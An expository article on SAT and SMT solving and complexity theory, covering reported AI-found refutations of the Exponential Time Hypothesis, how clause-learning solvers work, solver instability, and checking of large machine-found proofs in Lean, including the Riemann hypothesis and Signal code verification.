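The conjecture became popular because it gives much sharper results than P ≠ NP. Suppose a program can quickly translate a 3-SAT formula into a question about a graph whose size is proportional to the formula's. P ≠ NP then implies only that the graph question has no polynomial-time algorithm, which leaves open a huge range of running times. ETH implies that it has no subexponential algorithm. Researchers have derived hundreds of results of this kind.

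Ryan Williams of MIT told AFP that he was "on the record as a prominent skeptic" of the hypothesis (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

### The refutations of October 2026

OpenAI dated its preprint 17 October 2026, revised it on 25 October and announced it the next day. Anthropic announced its own refutation a few hours later, according to the Polish Geekweek report *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Each company credits an AI model with the proof.

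Both algorithms are deterministic. They do more than ETH forbids, since they count the situations that satisfy a formula instead of only deciding whether there is one. A count of zero means that the formula is unsatisfiable, which for an entailment question proves the conclusion. For formulas whose clauses have at most k variables, for any fixed k, both have a running time of

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

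where O(…) hides a constant factor. OpenAI's algorithm also needs only a polynomial amount of memory. If the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of n, its bound improves to 2^(O(n / √log n)), as Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, report. The exponent is n divided by a quantity that grows without limit, so it eventually falls below εn for every fixed ε, and this contradicts ETH.

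The improvement is very slow. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms natural, the exponent for the general bound would be about 0.71n at a million variables and 0.63n at a trillion. At a million variables, the 1985 algorithm, with an exponent of about 0.69n, would still be slightly better.

#### How OpenAI's method counts

Dias and Lima explain the main idea with a formula of 100 variables that splits in half. If no clause linked the first fifty variables to the other fifty, a program could count the solutions for each half and multiply the two counts, which takes 2 × 2⁵⁰ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas do not split because their clauses connect the variables too densely. OpenAI's method therefore changes the formula gradually until it splits, counts the solutions of the changed formula, and works back to the count for the original.

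The machine guard is small enough to show this by hand. Let d mean that the door is open, m that the motor has power and b that the blade is running, each 1 if true and 0 if false. The designer wants to know how many situations satisfy four conditions: rule 1 (not both d and m), rule 2 (if b, then m), d = 1 and b = 1. Each condition scores 1 in situations where it holds and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the four scores in each situation and adding the products over all eight situations gives the count.

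The variable m links the two rules. Now introduce a number T, and in rule 2 replace m by the blend

(1 − T)m + Tb.

At T = 0 the blend is m, so the rule is the original one. At T = 1 the blend is b, and the rule becomes "if b, then b", which no longer involves the motor. The conditions then split into two groups, one about the door and motor and the other about the blade. Each group has one good setting, so the total is 1 × 1 = 1.

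For other values of T, the score of rule 2 is 1 − b(1 − blend). Only situations with d = 1 and b = 1 contribute to the total. If m = 1, rule 1 fails and the product is 0. If m = 0, rule 1 scores 1 and rule 2 scores T. The total is therefore T, which graphs as a straight line. A program given the total and its slope at T = 1, both of which are 1, can extend the line back to T = 0 and get 0. No situation satisfies all four conditions, so the blade never runs while the door is open.

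In a large formula, the total is a polynomial of higher degree in T. The program computes the total, its slope, the rate at which the slope changes, and so on at several values of T where the formula splits, until it has enough data to determine the total at T = 0. The rates of change take the most computation because the formula splits only at the chosen values of T, not at nearby values.

A dense formula also never splits completely. The groups still have to share a few summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true, and the program goes through every combination of their values. Smaller groups take less time to count but need more summaries. Most of the preprint is about balancing these two effects so that every part of the running time stays subexponential. OpenAI proves its best bounds in an appendix with a different method, in which the program combines small tables of numbers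 along a network.

Dias and Lima prove that one form of splitting takes at least 2^(cn^(1/3)) steps, for some constant c > 0, to count the solutions of a simple chain of conditions such as "if x₂, then x₁" and "if x₃, then x₂", even though a person can count them at a glance. Their proof measures steps in a way that matches how the preprint evaluates the total. The bound does not apply to the preprint's sharper versions.

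#### Anthropic's method

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, describes a construction that also uses tables and networks. The network has K nodes, with a string of bits on the link between each pair. Each node has a table that gives a number for every combination of strings on its links. The task is to multiply the K numbers for each choice of strings and add up all the products. Anthropic's paper reduces counting solutions to this task. The program rewrites the network as a sum of easier networks with plus and minus signs, merges groups of nodes, and applies the same procedure to the result.

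This also explains the square root in the running time. Each level of the procedure squares the number of nodes, which doubles log K, and in the main version it divides the exponent per bit by √2. Once log K has grown by a factor of 100, the exponent per bit has fallen by a factor of √100, or 10.

#### How large a formula would have to be

Neither algorithm has any practical use. Dias and Lima traced the constants through OpenAI's proof for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable. The proof guarantees no gain over trying every row unless the total number of variables and clauses, written in binary, has more than a billion digits. No computer could store such a formula.

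According to Majdoddin, Anthropic's paper notes that its bound in terms of the number of clauses m beats trying every row only when log m exceeds 8,000, which means m has thousands of digits. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, he puts the point where the bound beats the best earlier algorithms at about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses. His own improvements lower this to 2⁴²⁰, or roughly 10¹²⁶, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He also argues that better constants cannot close the gap, because for general 3-SAT no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's could gain anything below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. These figures come from his preprint, written with help from Anthropic's models, and count only the largest term in the running time.

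#### The state of the review

Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent review of both claims, along with Williams. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported that the outcome was still pending on 7 November.

Both companies also report that Lean, a program for checking formal proofs, has accepted their arguments. *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, on the Czech site Root.cz, reports that the version of OpenAI's argument checked in Lean has a slightly weaker running time than the paper's, but one that is still enough to refute ETH.

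Specialists have meanwhile described the result in different ways. Brunner and colleagues call ETH false without reservation. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) refers to the "reported" algorithms, and *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) refers to preprints that "claim to refute" the hypothesis. Dias and Lima accept OpenAI's proofs without assessing them, so their detailed account does not confirm the result.

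The refutation is probably correct. Two companies reached it by different constructions, so a mistake in one paper would not invalidate the other, and both report formal checks. According to John D. Cook, Shiva Kintali also posted a simplified version of OpenAI's proof on the day of the announcement. The reviewers have not yet reported, though, and anyone who relies on the result should say so.

### Why the new algorithm cannot be a short resolution proof

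The new algorithms establish in subexponential time that a formula is unsatisfiable. By Chvátal and Szemerédi's theorem, every resolution proof of unsatisfiability for random formulas is exponentially long. The algorithms would contradict the theorem if their runs amounted to resolution proofs of similar length.

Suppose that it did. More exactly, suppose one could turn any run on an unsatisfiable formula into a resolution refutation whose length is at most polynomial in the running time. Take random formulas with n variables and 6n clauses. The number of clauses is a fixed multiple of n, so OpenAI's better bound applies, and the refutation would have at most

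2^(Cn / √log n)

clauses for some constant C. By Chvátal and Szemerédi's theorem it almost always has at least 2^(δn), for some fixed δ above zero. Once √log n is larger than C/δ, the upper limit is below the lower one, which is impossible. So no such conversion exists.

The pigeonhole formulas would not have been enough for this argument. For v variables, Haken's lower bound is only about 2^(c√v), and an algorithm that takes 2^(v / √log v) steps does not beat it. The clause that assigns each pigeon a hole also gets longer as holes are added, whereas OpenAI's bound holds for clauses of a fixed length.

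The algorithm adds, multiplies and subtracts counts and reconstructs a polynomial from its values, whereas resolution only derives one clause from two others. A complete record of a run that ends in zero is still a proof in Cook and Reckhow's broad sense, since a simple program can check every step. So if the refutation of ETH stands, every unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula has a subexponential proof in some format, though for random formulas that format cannot be resolution. Solvers that build resolution proofs are still subject to the old lower bounds.

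### Which results depend on ETH

The results that assumed ETH lose their support if it is false. Geekweek reports that Anthropic estimates more than 800 published papers relied on ETH. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

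Some of these results would be wrong. *Monotone Local Search* lists problems that would have subexponential algorithms if 3-SAT did, including Vertex Cover, which asks for a small set of points in a network that touches every link. Other results would only become open again. The same paper considers problems whose solution must be connected. A natural way to express connectedness in 3-SAT uses about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n outweighs the speedup from the new algorithms.

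Cluster Editing asks whether adding or removing at most k links can divide a network into separate groups, with every two members of a group linked. Under ETH, no algorithm solves it in time subexponential in k. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives a way to turn any 3-SAT algorithm into one for Cluster Editing, with a running time that depends on that of the 3-SAT algorithm. This required a new proof because a faster 3-SAT algorithm did not directly give a faster one for Cluster Editing.

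Brunner and colleagues argue that most results in the literature still hold with slightly weaker exponents. They suggest returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It states that no algorithm solves SAT on formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any ε above zero. The new algorithms do not contradict SH, because they divide the exponent by roughly √log L, and SH only rules out dividing it by a power of L. For L = 10²⁰, √log L is less than 7, while even L^0.1 is 100.

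They also give a general rule: if a translation turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into a question of size at most about s^b, then under SH no algorithm answers questions of size N in 2^(N^(1/b − ε)) steps. The table shows the consequences for three problems. Its entries omit polynomial factors, and o(n) stands for any function that becomes negligible compared with n.

| Problem | Running time ruled out under ETH | Running time ruled out under SH |
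|---|---|---|
| Colour the n points of a network with three colours so that linked points differ | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(O(n^(1−ε))) |
| Find a round trip through all n points of a network drawn without crossings | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(O(n^(1/2−ε))) |
| In a k × k grid of points, choose one point per row so that all chosen points are linked | 2^(o(k log k)) | 2^(O(k^(1−ε))) |

Little is lost for the first two problems. The loss is real for the grid problem, because a running time of 2^(O(k)) was impossible under ETH and is possible under SH. Researchers who adopt SH can keep most of their theorems, but SH is also an unproved conjecture, and it has been used and scrutinized less than ETH had been.

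Other results do not depend on ETH. The theorems about resolution by Haken and by Chvátal and Szemerédi require no assumptions about other methods. The lower bounds for ALC, SROIQ and Presburger arithmetic are also proved unconditionally, as is the undecidability of first-order logic. 3-SAT is NP-complete however long it takes to solve, because NP-completeness concerns translations between problems.

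P versus NP is also still open. The new running times grow far faster than any polynomial, and a subexponential algorithm does not show that a polynomial one exists. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that the refutation of ETH lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that a later result raised it to 96%.

That result concerns VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Anthropic and OpenAI both claimed on 23 November 2026 to have proved it, with Lean formalisations. Their proofs give lower bounds on the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent (a relative of the determinant) of an n × n matrix. Anthropic's bound is exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) and OpenAI's is exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)). Both grow faster than any polynomial in n.

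## Why do solvers usually finish, and when do they not?

Engineers routinely solve formulas with a million variables, although a truth table for such a formula would have more than 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ rows. This is consistent with the worst-case results, which only show that some formulas of each size are hard. Most formulas that come from circuits, timetables and programs are much easier, but nobody has found a reliable way to tell in advance which ones are.

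### Learning from a conflict

Most SAT solvers for industrial formulas use conflict-driven clause learning. Such a solver guesses values for the variables one at a time and works out what follows from each guess. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the combination of values that caused it. Biere (2023) names GRASP (1997) and Chaff (2001) among the first such solvers.

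Suppose a company wants to know whether it can build a device that meets five conditions. The variables a, b, c, d and e are true if the device has an alarm, a bell, a camera, a display and an extra battery, respectively.

| Clause | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬c ∨ d | A camera needs a display. |
| 2 | ¬a ∨ ¬d ∨ e | An alarm and a display together need an extra battery. |
| 3 | ¬a ∨ ¬d ∨ ¬e | An alarm, a display and an extra battery do not all fit. |
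| 4 | c ∨ d | The device has a camera or a display. |
| 5 | a ∨ b | The device has an alarm or a bell. |

1. **Guess.** The solver guesses that a is true. Nothing follows yet, so it guesses b, and then c.
2. **Propagate.** When all the alternatives in a clause but one are false, the last one has to be true. Clause 1 now forces d, and clause 2 then forces e.
3. **Find the conflict.** With a, d and e all true, clause 3 fails.
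4. **Learn a clause.** The solver traces the conflict back. Clause 3 failed because of a, d and e, but e followed from a and d by clause 2, so a and d are enough to cause the conflict. The solver adds clause 6, ¬a ∨ ¬d.
5. **Jump back.** The guess about the bell had nothing to do with the conflict. The solver therefore returns to the point where it had guessed only a, dropping b and c together. Clause 6 now makes d false, clause 1 makes c false, and clause 4 fails. Clauses 1 and 4 together imply d, so the solver adds d as clause 7 and drops its last guess.
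6. **Finish.** Clause 7 makes d true, clause 6 makes a false and clause 5 makes b true. All five conditions now hold whatever the values of c and e, so the company can build a device with a display and a bell.

If the company also required every display to have an alarm, step 6 would require a to be both true and false. The solver would have no guess left to withdraw, so it would report "unsatisfiable".

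Clause 6 rules out a quarter of all rows, and would do so even in a formula with a million variables. It follows from clauses 2 and 3 by a single resolution step, and every other learned clause also comes from resolution steps.

The solver also restarts from time to time, dropping all its guesses but keeping what it has learned. A restart after the first conflict would have removed the guess about the alarm and kept clause 6. Solvers usually start by guessing variables that appeared in recent conflicts, so the next attempt often begins with a different variable.

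SMT solvers run the same loop with extra modules for arithmetic and other subjects. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues give an example in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*. The query requires x < 0, y < 0, and either x + y > 0 or xy < 0. The SAT part treats each inequality as a plain true-or-false variable. If it guesses that x + y > 0, the arithmetic module reports a conflict, because two negative numbers have a negative sum. The solver then has to make xy < 0 true, which also conflicts, because two negative numbers have a positive product. The query is therefore unsatisfiable.

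### Small formulas that are hard

A random 3-SAT formula with a few hundred variables can be too hard for a solver that handles industrial formulas a thousand times larger. Each clause contains three variables chosen at random, each negated with probability one half. In *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (1992), David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque varied the number of clauses and found that the search took longest at about 4.3 clauses per variable, where roughly half of the formulas were satisfiable. Later estimates put the boundary between mostly satisfiable and mostly unsatisfiable formulas near 4.27 for large formulas.

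With far fewer clauses than at the boundary, a formula has so many solutions that almost any sequence of guesses leads to one, while with far more, contradictions appear after a few guesses. Near the boundary, the solver often has to guess the values of many variables before it reaches a contradiction showing that an early guess was wrong.

A short calculation shows why adding clauses must eventually make the formulas unsatisfiable. A clause excludes one of the eight combinations of values for its three variables, so each row satisfies m random clauses with probability (7/8)ᵐ. The average number of satisfying rows is therefore

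2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ,

which falls below 1 once m exceeds about 5.19n. The actual boundary is lower because the average is misleading. With 100 variables and 427 clauses, the average is about 220,000 satisfying rows, yet around half of the formulas have none. The value 4.27 itself comes from experiments and from methods of statistical physics. Mathematicians have proved only that the boundary lies between about 3.52 and 4.49.

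### What makes industrial formulas easier

Engineers build circuits and programs from parts, and most conditions in the formulas that describe them involve variables within one part, a pattern researchers call community structure. Zack Newsham and colleagues reported in 2014 that this structure predicted solvers' running times better than the number of variables or clauses did. But Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia showed in 2016 that formulas with strong community structure can still require exponentially long resolution proofs.

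Solvers may also finish because a few variables control the rest. In *Backdoors to Typical Case Complexity* (2003), Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman defined a backdoor as a set of variables that, given the right values, leaves a formula that a simple procedure can solve. One of their examples, a logistics planning problem, had 6,783 variables and a backdoor of 12, which have only 4,096 combinations of values. But the 12 variables are not known in advance, and searching for the smallest backdoor can be harder than solving the formula.

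No measure of structure predicts running time reliably, and any measure that averages over a whole formula can miss a small, hard part. For example, if the pigeonhole formula for 21 pigeons and 20 holes is added to an easy formula with a million variables, using 420 new variables, the average barely changes, but a solver that relies on resolution alone will probably never finish.

A solver with another technique may handle the same formula easily. *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026) describes a solver that first looks for symmetries. In the pigeonhole formula, the pigeons are interchangeable, so a program can add clauses that fix their order and avoid examining the same arrangement again with the pigeons swapped. *Benchmarks selection*, from the Pseudo-Boolean Competition, reports that the organisers of this related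 contest wanted to limit the number of easy problems but found that a problem is only easy for a particular algorithm.

### The same formula with a different seed

Solvers make some of their choices at random, and a number called the seed determines these choices. Carla Gomes, Bart Selman, Nuno Crato and Henry Kautz studied how such choices affect running time in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2000). One of their problems was to complete a partly filled Latin square, a grid in which each symbol occurs once in every row and column. When they ran a randomised solver on the same square many times, some runs finished almost immediately, while others showed no sign of finishing.

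The running times had a heavy tail, meaning that the proportion of runs still going after time t fell only like a power of t:

P(running time > t) ≈ C / t^α.

Suppose, for example, that the proportion of runs still going after t seconds is 1/√t, for t of at least 1. Half of the runs finish within 4 seconds, but a tenth are still going after 100 seconds and a hundredth after 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. The average running time in this model is infinite. Real SAT solvers always finish eventually if they have enough memory, so their average is finite, but it can be so large that the difference doesn't matter in practice.

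Restarting solves the problem in this example. If the user stops each run after 4 seconds and tries a new seed, an attempt takes 3 seconds on average and succeeds half the time, so the expected total is 6 seconds. A single run would have an 11% chance of being unfinished after 80 seconds. The chance that twenty separate 4-second attempts would all fail is about one in a million.

Backdoors help to explain why some runs finish sooner than others. A run that happens to guess the controlling variables early finishes quickly, whereas one that starts with a bad guess elsewhere may explore a huge number of useless combinations first. Parallel solvers exploit this by making many attempts at once. Schreiber and colleagues' solver runs copies of the same program that differ mainly in simple random settings such as their seeds. However, changing the seed does not help if every proof the solver can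 build is extremely long.

### How many formulas remain unsolved

The SAT Competition tests solvers on a new selection of formulas each year. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports on 400 formulas with a time limit of 5,000 seconds each. The winner of the main track solved 327, leaving 73 (18%) unsolved. The next two solvers solved 321 and 317. Some of these failures may not have been due to the search, because several runs ran out of memory and crashed, and an "unsatisfiable" answer did not count if its proof took too long to check.

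In 2026, the winner of the main track solved 276 formulas within 5,000 seconds each, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a research group that competed in the parallel and cloud tracks. The formulas change every year, so this total doesn't show that solvers got worse. The group's own solver solved 300 with 32 processor cores and 1,000 seconds per formula, and 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds. The 800-core runs allowed 32 times as much processor time per formula as the main track but solved only 25 more formulas than its winner. This comparison is rough because the solvers and machines also differed.

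Better software has made a larger difference. Biere (2024) tested winning solvers from different years on the same computers and the same formulas from 2022. The 2016 winner solved 237 of the formulas and a 2021 winner solved 284. The 2023 winner solved only 272, so a newer solver isn't always better on a given set of formulas.

Even a small change in how a solver guesses can help it solve some formulas and make it fail on others it used to solve. *SAT-ACT* (2026) compared the solver CaDiCaL with a version in which a neural network guided the guesses, using all 1,200 main-track formulas from 2023 to 2025. Both versions solved 752 formulas, only the original solved another 16, only the guided version solved another 21, and neither solved the remaining 411.

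Results for SMT solvers depend heavily on the kind of question. The table combines two divisions of the 2025 SMT competition, reported in SMT-COMP's *BV (Single Query Track)* (2025) and *ABV (Single Query Track)* (2025), with an experiment on 2026 competition problems from *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026). All three used a time limit of 1,200 seconds.

| Kind of question | Queries | Solved | Unsolved |
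|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length binary numbers, with "for every" and "there is" | 1,040 | 952 by the best solver | 88 |
| The same, with arrays | 2,487 | 1,315 by the best solver | 1,172 |
| Linear arithmetic on real numbers, without "for every" or "there is" | 519 | 511 by at least one of five solver configurations | 8 |

In the division with arrays, only 448 of the best solver's 1,172 failures were timeouts. The other 724 runs ended without an answer for some other reason, so a longer time limit might not have helped them.

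Competition organisers leave out many problems that every solver can handle, because they want problems that separate good solvers from better ones. These percentages therefore do not show how often solvers fail in everyday use.

### When rewording a question changes the answer

Program verifiers such as Dafny and F* translate a programmer's statement of what a program should do into queries for an SMT solver. Proofs can fail at this stage after changes that don't affect the meaning, such as renaming a variable, which researchers call instability.

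In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) measured solver instability on 17,043 queries from six verification projects. They made variants of each query by shuffling the order of its conditions, renaming its symbols, or giving the solver a new random seed. Each method produced 60 variants of a query, and the solver Z3 had 60 seconds for each. The changes preserved the query's meaning, so every variant of a provable query was also provable. The researchers called a query stable if Z3 proved at least 95% of its variants, unsolvable if it proved fewer than 5%, and unstable if the proportion lay in between. They used statistical tests to allow for chance, and also called a query unstable if the three methods gave different results.

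With the newest version of Z3 at the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable. The figure reached 5.0% in Komodo, a security program verified with Dafny. At these rates, a project with thousands of queries will have dozens that may fail after an unrelated edit. The rate may be higher during development, because the researchers tested finished projects whose developers had already repaired the most troublesome proofs.

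New versions of the solver made some projects less stable. Zhou and colleagues found 285 queries that were stable under one version of Z3 and unstable under a version released about a year later. They traced 192 of these to two small edits to Z3's code, both of which affected how it ordered alternatives joined by "or". Raising the time limit from 60 to 150 seconds hardly changed the proportion of unstable queries in the two projects the researchers examined.

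Later studies looked for causes. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2024), in *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, attributed 78% of the instability in existing verification queries to irrelevant conditions, which give the solver more ways to go wrong. Cebeci and colleagues spent days on each of 11 unstable queries and traced six to bugs in Z3, two to unsuitable settings, and three to features that worked as designed but not as users expected.

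One of their examples has only two conditions:

- A(0) or B(0) is true.
- For every x, both A(x) and B(x) are false.

The conditions contradict each other at x = 0. Z3 can't try every x, so in this case it applies the second condition to a value of x only if it treats the expression A(x) as relevant. If Z3 satisfies the first condition by making A(0) true, it applies the second condition to 0 and finds the contradiction. If it makes B(0) true first, it may treat A(0) as irrelevant, never try x = 0, and return "unknown". When Cebeci and colleagues made Z3 choose its branches uniformly at random, it proved the contradiction half the time.

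Cebeci and colleagues conjecture that most of the instability verifiers face today comes from such fixable problems rather than from the theoretical difficulty of the questions. The Mariposa results give this some support, since one of the six projects had almost no unstable queries after its developers worked extensively on their proofs by hand. However, Cebeci and colleagues did not choose their 11 queries systematically, and they acknowledge that solvers will always need heuristics, rules of thumb that sometimes fail.

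Instability is also more common among harder queries. In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) tested 60,000 reordered queries on Z3 and cvc5. Among queries from model checking, which searches a program's possible states for errors, 8% of a random selection were unstable under Z3, compared with 29% of queries on which at least one of the two solvers had timed out. The second group partly selects for instability, because a query can enter it through one unlucky run, but running times also varied more for harder queries when every variant finished. Some queries took nearly sixteen minutes in their original order and almost no time in their fastest order.

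### What a timeout measures

Whether a solver times out depends on the solver and the wording of the question, as well as on whether the claim is true. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tests solvers on queries from projects that programmers had already verified with Z3. On 3,195 queries from the verifier F*, cvc5 proved 54.9% and Alt-Ergo 59.3%. If Z3's proofs are correct, the claims these solvers didn't prove are also true. The comparison favors Z3, because the programmers had worked on their proofs until Z3 accepted them. On queries from another verifier, Verus, cvc5 proved 95.3% within 60 seconds.

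The same thing can happen when a solver changes. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes memory-handling code that Ochem had proved correct seven years earlier. The code had not changed, but the latest prover could not complete the proof. An AI agent added the missing hints in about an hour, and the prover then accepted the code. This is only one case, and Ochem works for AdaCore, which sells these verification tools. But it fits what Zhou and colleagues found about new versions of Z3.

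Hints of this kind are often simple. *Dissect-and-Restore* (2025) gives the example of proving in Dafny that a set has fewer elements than another set that strictly contains it. The programmer first has to state that removing the larger set's elements from the smaller set leaves nothing. The hint adds no assumption, since Dafny proves it before using it.

If a solver times out, the user can try a new seed, another solver, or a different order of premises. The user can also add a few intermediate steps or remove premises that seem irrelevant. Removing premises is safe when the aim is a proof, because anything that follows from some of the premises also follows from all of them. One proof from a sound solver settles the question, even if every other attempt timed out. If every attempt times out, the answer is still "unknown", and the timeouts are evidence against the claim only to the extent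 that false claims of that kind time out more often than true ones.

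## If proofs are hard to find but easy to check, does that remove the limit?

Easy checking removes only part of the limit. A simple program can check a proof in time roughly proportional to its length, however long the search took. AI systems have also become much better at searching, and in November 2026 a mathematician working with one announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. But nobody can tell in advance whether the next search will succeed, and some proofs are too long to write down. A checker also confirms only the statement as written, which may differ from what its author meant.

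### How a program checks a solver's work

When a SAT solver reports "unsatisfiable", its proof is usually a log of the clauses it learned, in order, ending with the empty clause. A checker confirms that each clause follows from the ones before it.

In the example of the device with an alarm and a display, the solver learned clause 6, ¬a ∨ ¬d, from a conflict. To check this clause, a program assumes the opposite, that a and d are both true. Clause 2 then forces e to be true, which violates clause 3, so clause 6 follows. The checker does not have to guess, and the log leaves out the solver's useless guesses about the bell and the camera.

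In the widely used DRAT format, the log lists the clauses but not the earlier clauses each one was derived from. The checker has to find these, which can take as long as the original search. The LRAT format, introduced in 2017, includes them. The entry for clause 6 would list clauses 2 and 3, and the checker would look only at those, so its total time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the log.

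Such a checker can be short enough for people to prove it correct. In 2021, Yong Kiam Tan, Marijn Heule and Magnus Myreen proved a checker called cake_lpr correct, and their proof covers the compiled machine code as well as the program text. A bug in the solver then does little harm, because the checker will reject a log with a false step.

A proof can be easy to check in this sense and still be enormous. In 2016, Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a question about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. They asked whether one can colour all the whole numbers red or blue so that no triple has a single colour. In the formula, each number has a variable that is true if the number is red, and each triple contributes two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5 these are

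x₃ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅ and ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅,

which rule out all blue and all red. A suitable colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but none exists for 1 to 7,825.

The colouring needs one bit per number, so it fits into 978 bytes. The proof that the next case is impossible took up almost 200 terabytes, about 200 billion times as much. A cluster with 800 processor cores found it in about two days. The researchers also published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate the full proof, and another group later confirmed the result with a formally verified checker. A truth table would have had more than 10²³⁵⁵ rows, so the proof took far less work than checking every row, but a proof a thousand times longer would have been very hard to produce or check.

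### Lean and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Solver logs cover only propositional logic. For most mathematics, and for detailed claims about programs, people use a proof assistant such as Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains that a large program in Lean, called the elaborator, translates what a person or an AI system has written into a minimal language. A small program called the kernel then checks the translation step by step. Nobody has to trust the author of the proof or the elaborator, because the kernel should reject the proof if either introduces a mistake.

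The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs and is closely connected with the primes. It states that every zero of the function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If the hypothesis is true, the primes are spread along the number line about as evenly as they can be.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean library but no ordinary written proof. The library has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The library builds only on Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library.

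A day later, the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization, the nonprofit that develops Lean, endorsed a joint statement that they had full confidence in the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as certifying that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct".

On 12 November, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any proof described as verified in Lean. The table gives the answers for Alpöge's proof, which Xataka, TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* and *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) report.

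| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | The library proves the statement that was already in Mathlib, which Alpöge did not write. |
| Does the library compile? | All 175,187 files compile without errors. Dozens of people built the library separately and obtained the same proof file. |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | Two comparison tools matched the five main theorems to their intended statements. |
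| Does it exploit a bug in Lean? | Several independently written checkers accepted the proof. |

The search for the proof took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, according to Alpöge's note. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of the checks and kept a public log. The proof file is 61.6 gigabytes, but the checker nanoda accepted it in about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, in just over three minutes. A third, lean4lean, initially hit a step limit on five of the files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. By 22 November, Lean's official kernel had accepted every file separately but had not finished a second check of the complete proof.

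The checks do not explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understands it yet.

### The cryptographic code of Signal

Engineers can use the same method for software. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof Code had verified code from libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe three kinds of work:

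1. People and AI agents wrote a specification in Lean of the security properties that the code should have. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human experts reviewed every specification.
2. The system used a formal description of AArch64, the instruction set of 64-bit Arm processors, which gives the effect of each machine instruction.
3. Other agents searched for proofs without human guidance. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification.

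The proofs cover the handshake that starts a conversation and the procedure that keeps changing the keys during it. The properties proved are authentication, secrecy of the handshake, forward secrecy (someone who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages) and post-compromise security (the conversation becomes secure again after a temporary theft). The proofs apply to the machine instructions that the compiler produced from the source code, so a compiler error that broke one of these properties would have been noticed.

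The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that about 1.2 million concern the protocol and 5.3 million the machine code. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that the kernel cannot check against anything. Agents also audited the work and marked about 1% of the codebase for people to examine. The project took four weeks, although earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation helped, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*.

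The result does not cover the whole app. Libnanews' *Signal* (2026) points out that the proofs assume each low-level cryptographic operation meets its contract, a statement of what the operation does. The proof also would not rule out a version of the app with extra code that copies messages to a third party, because the encryption could still work exactly as specified.

### How much the search has improved

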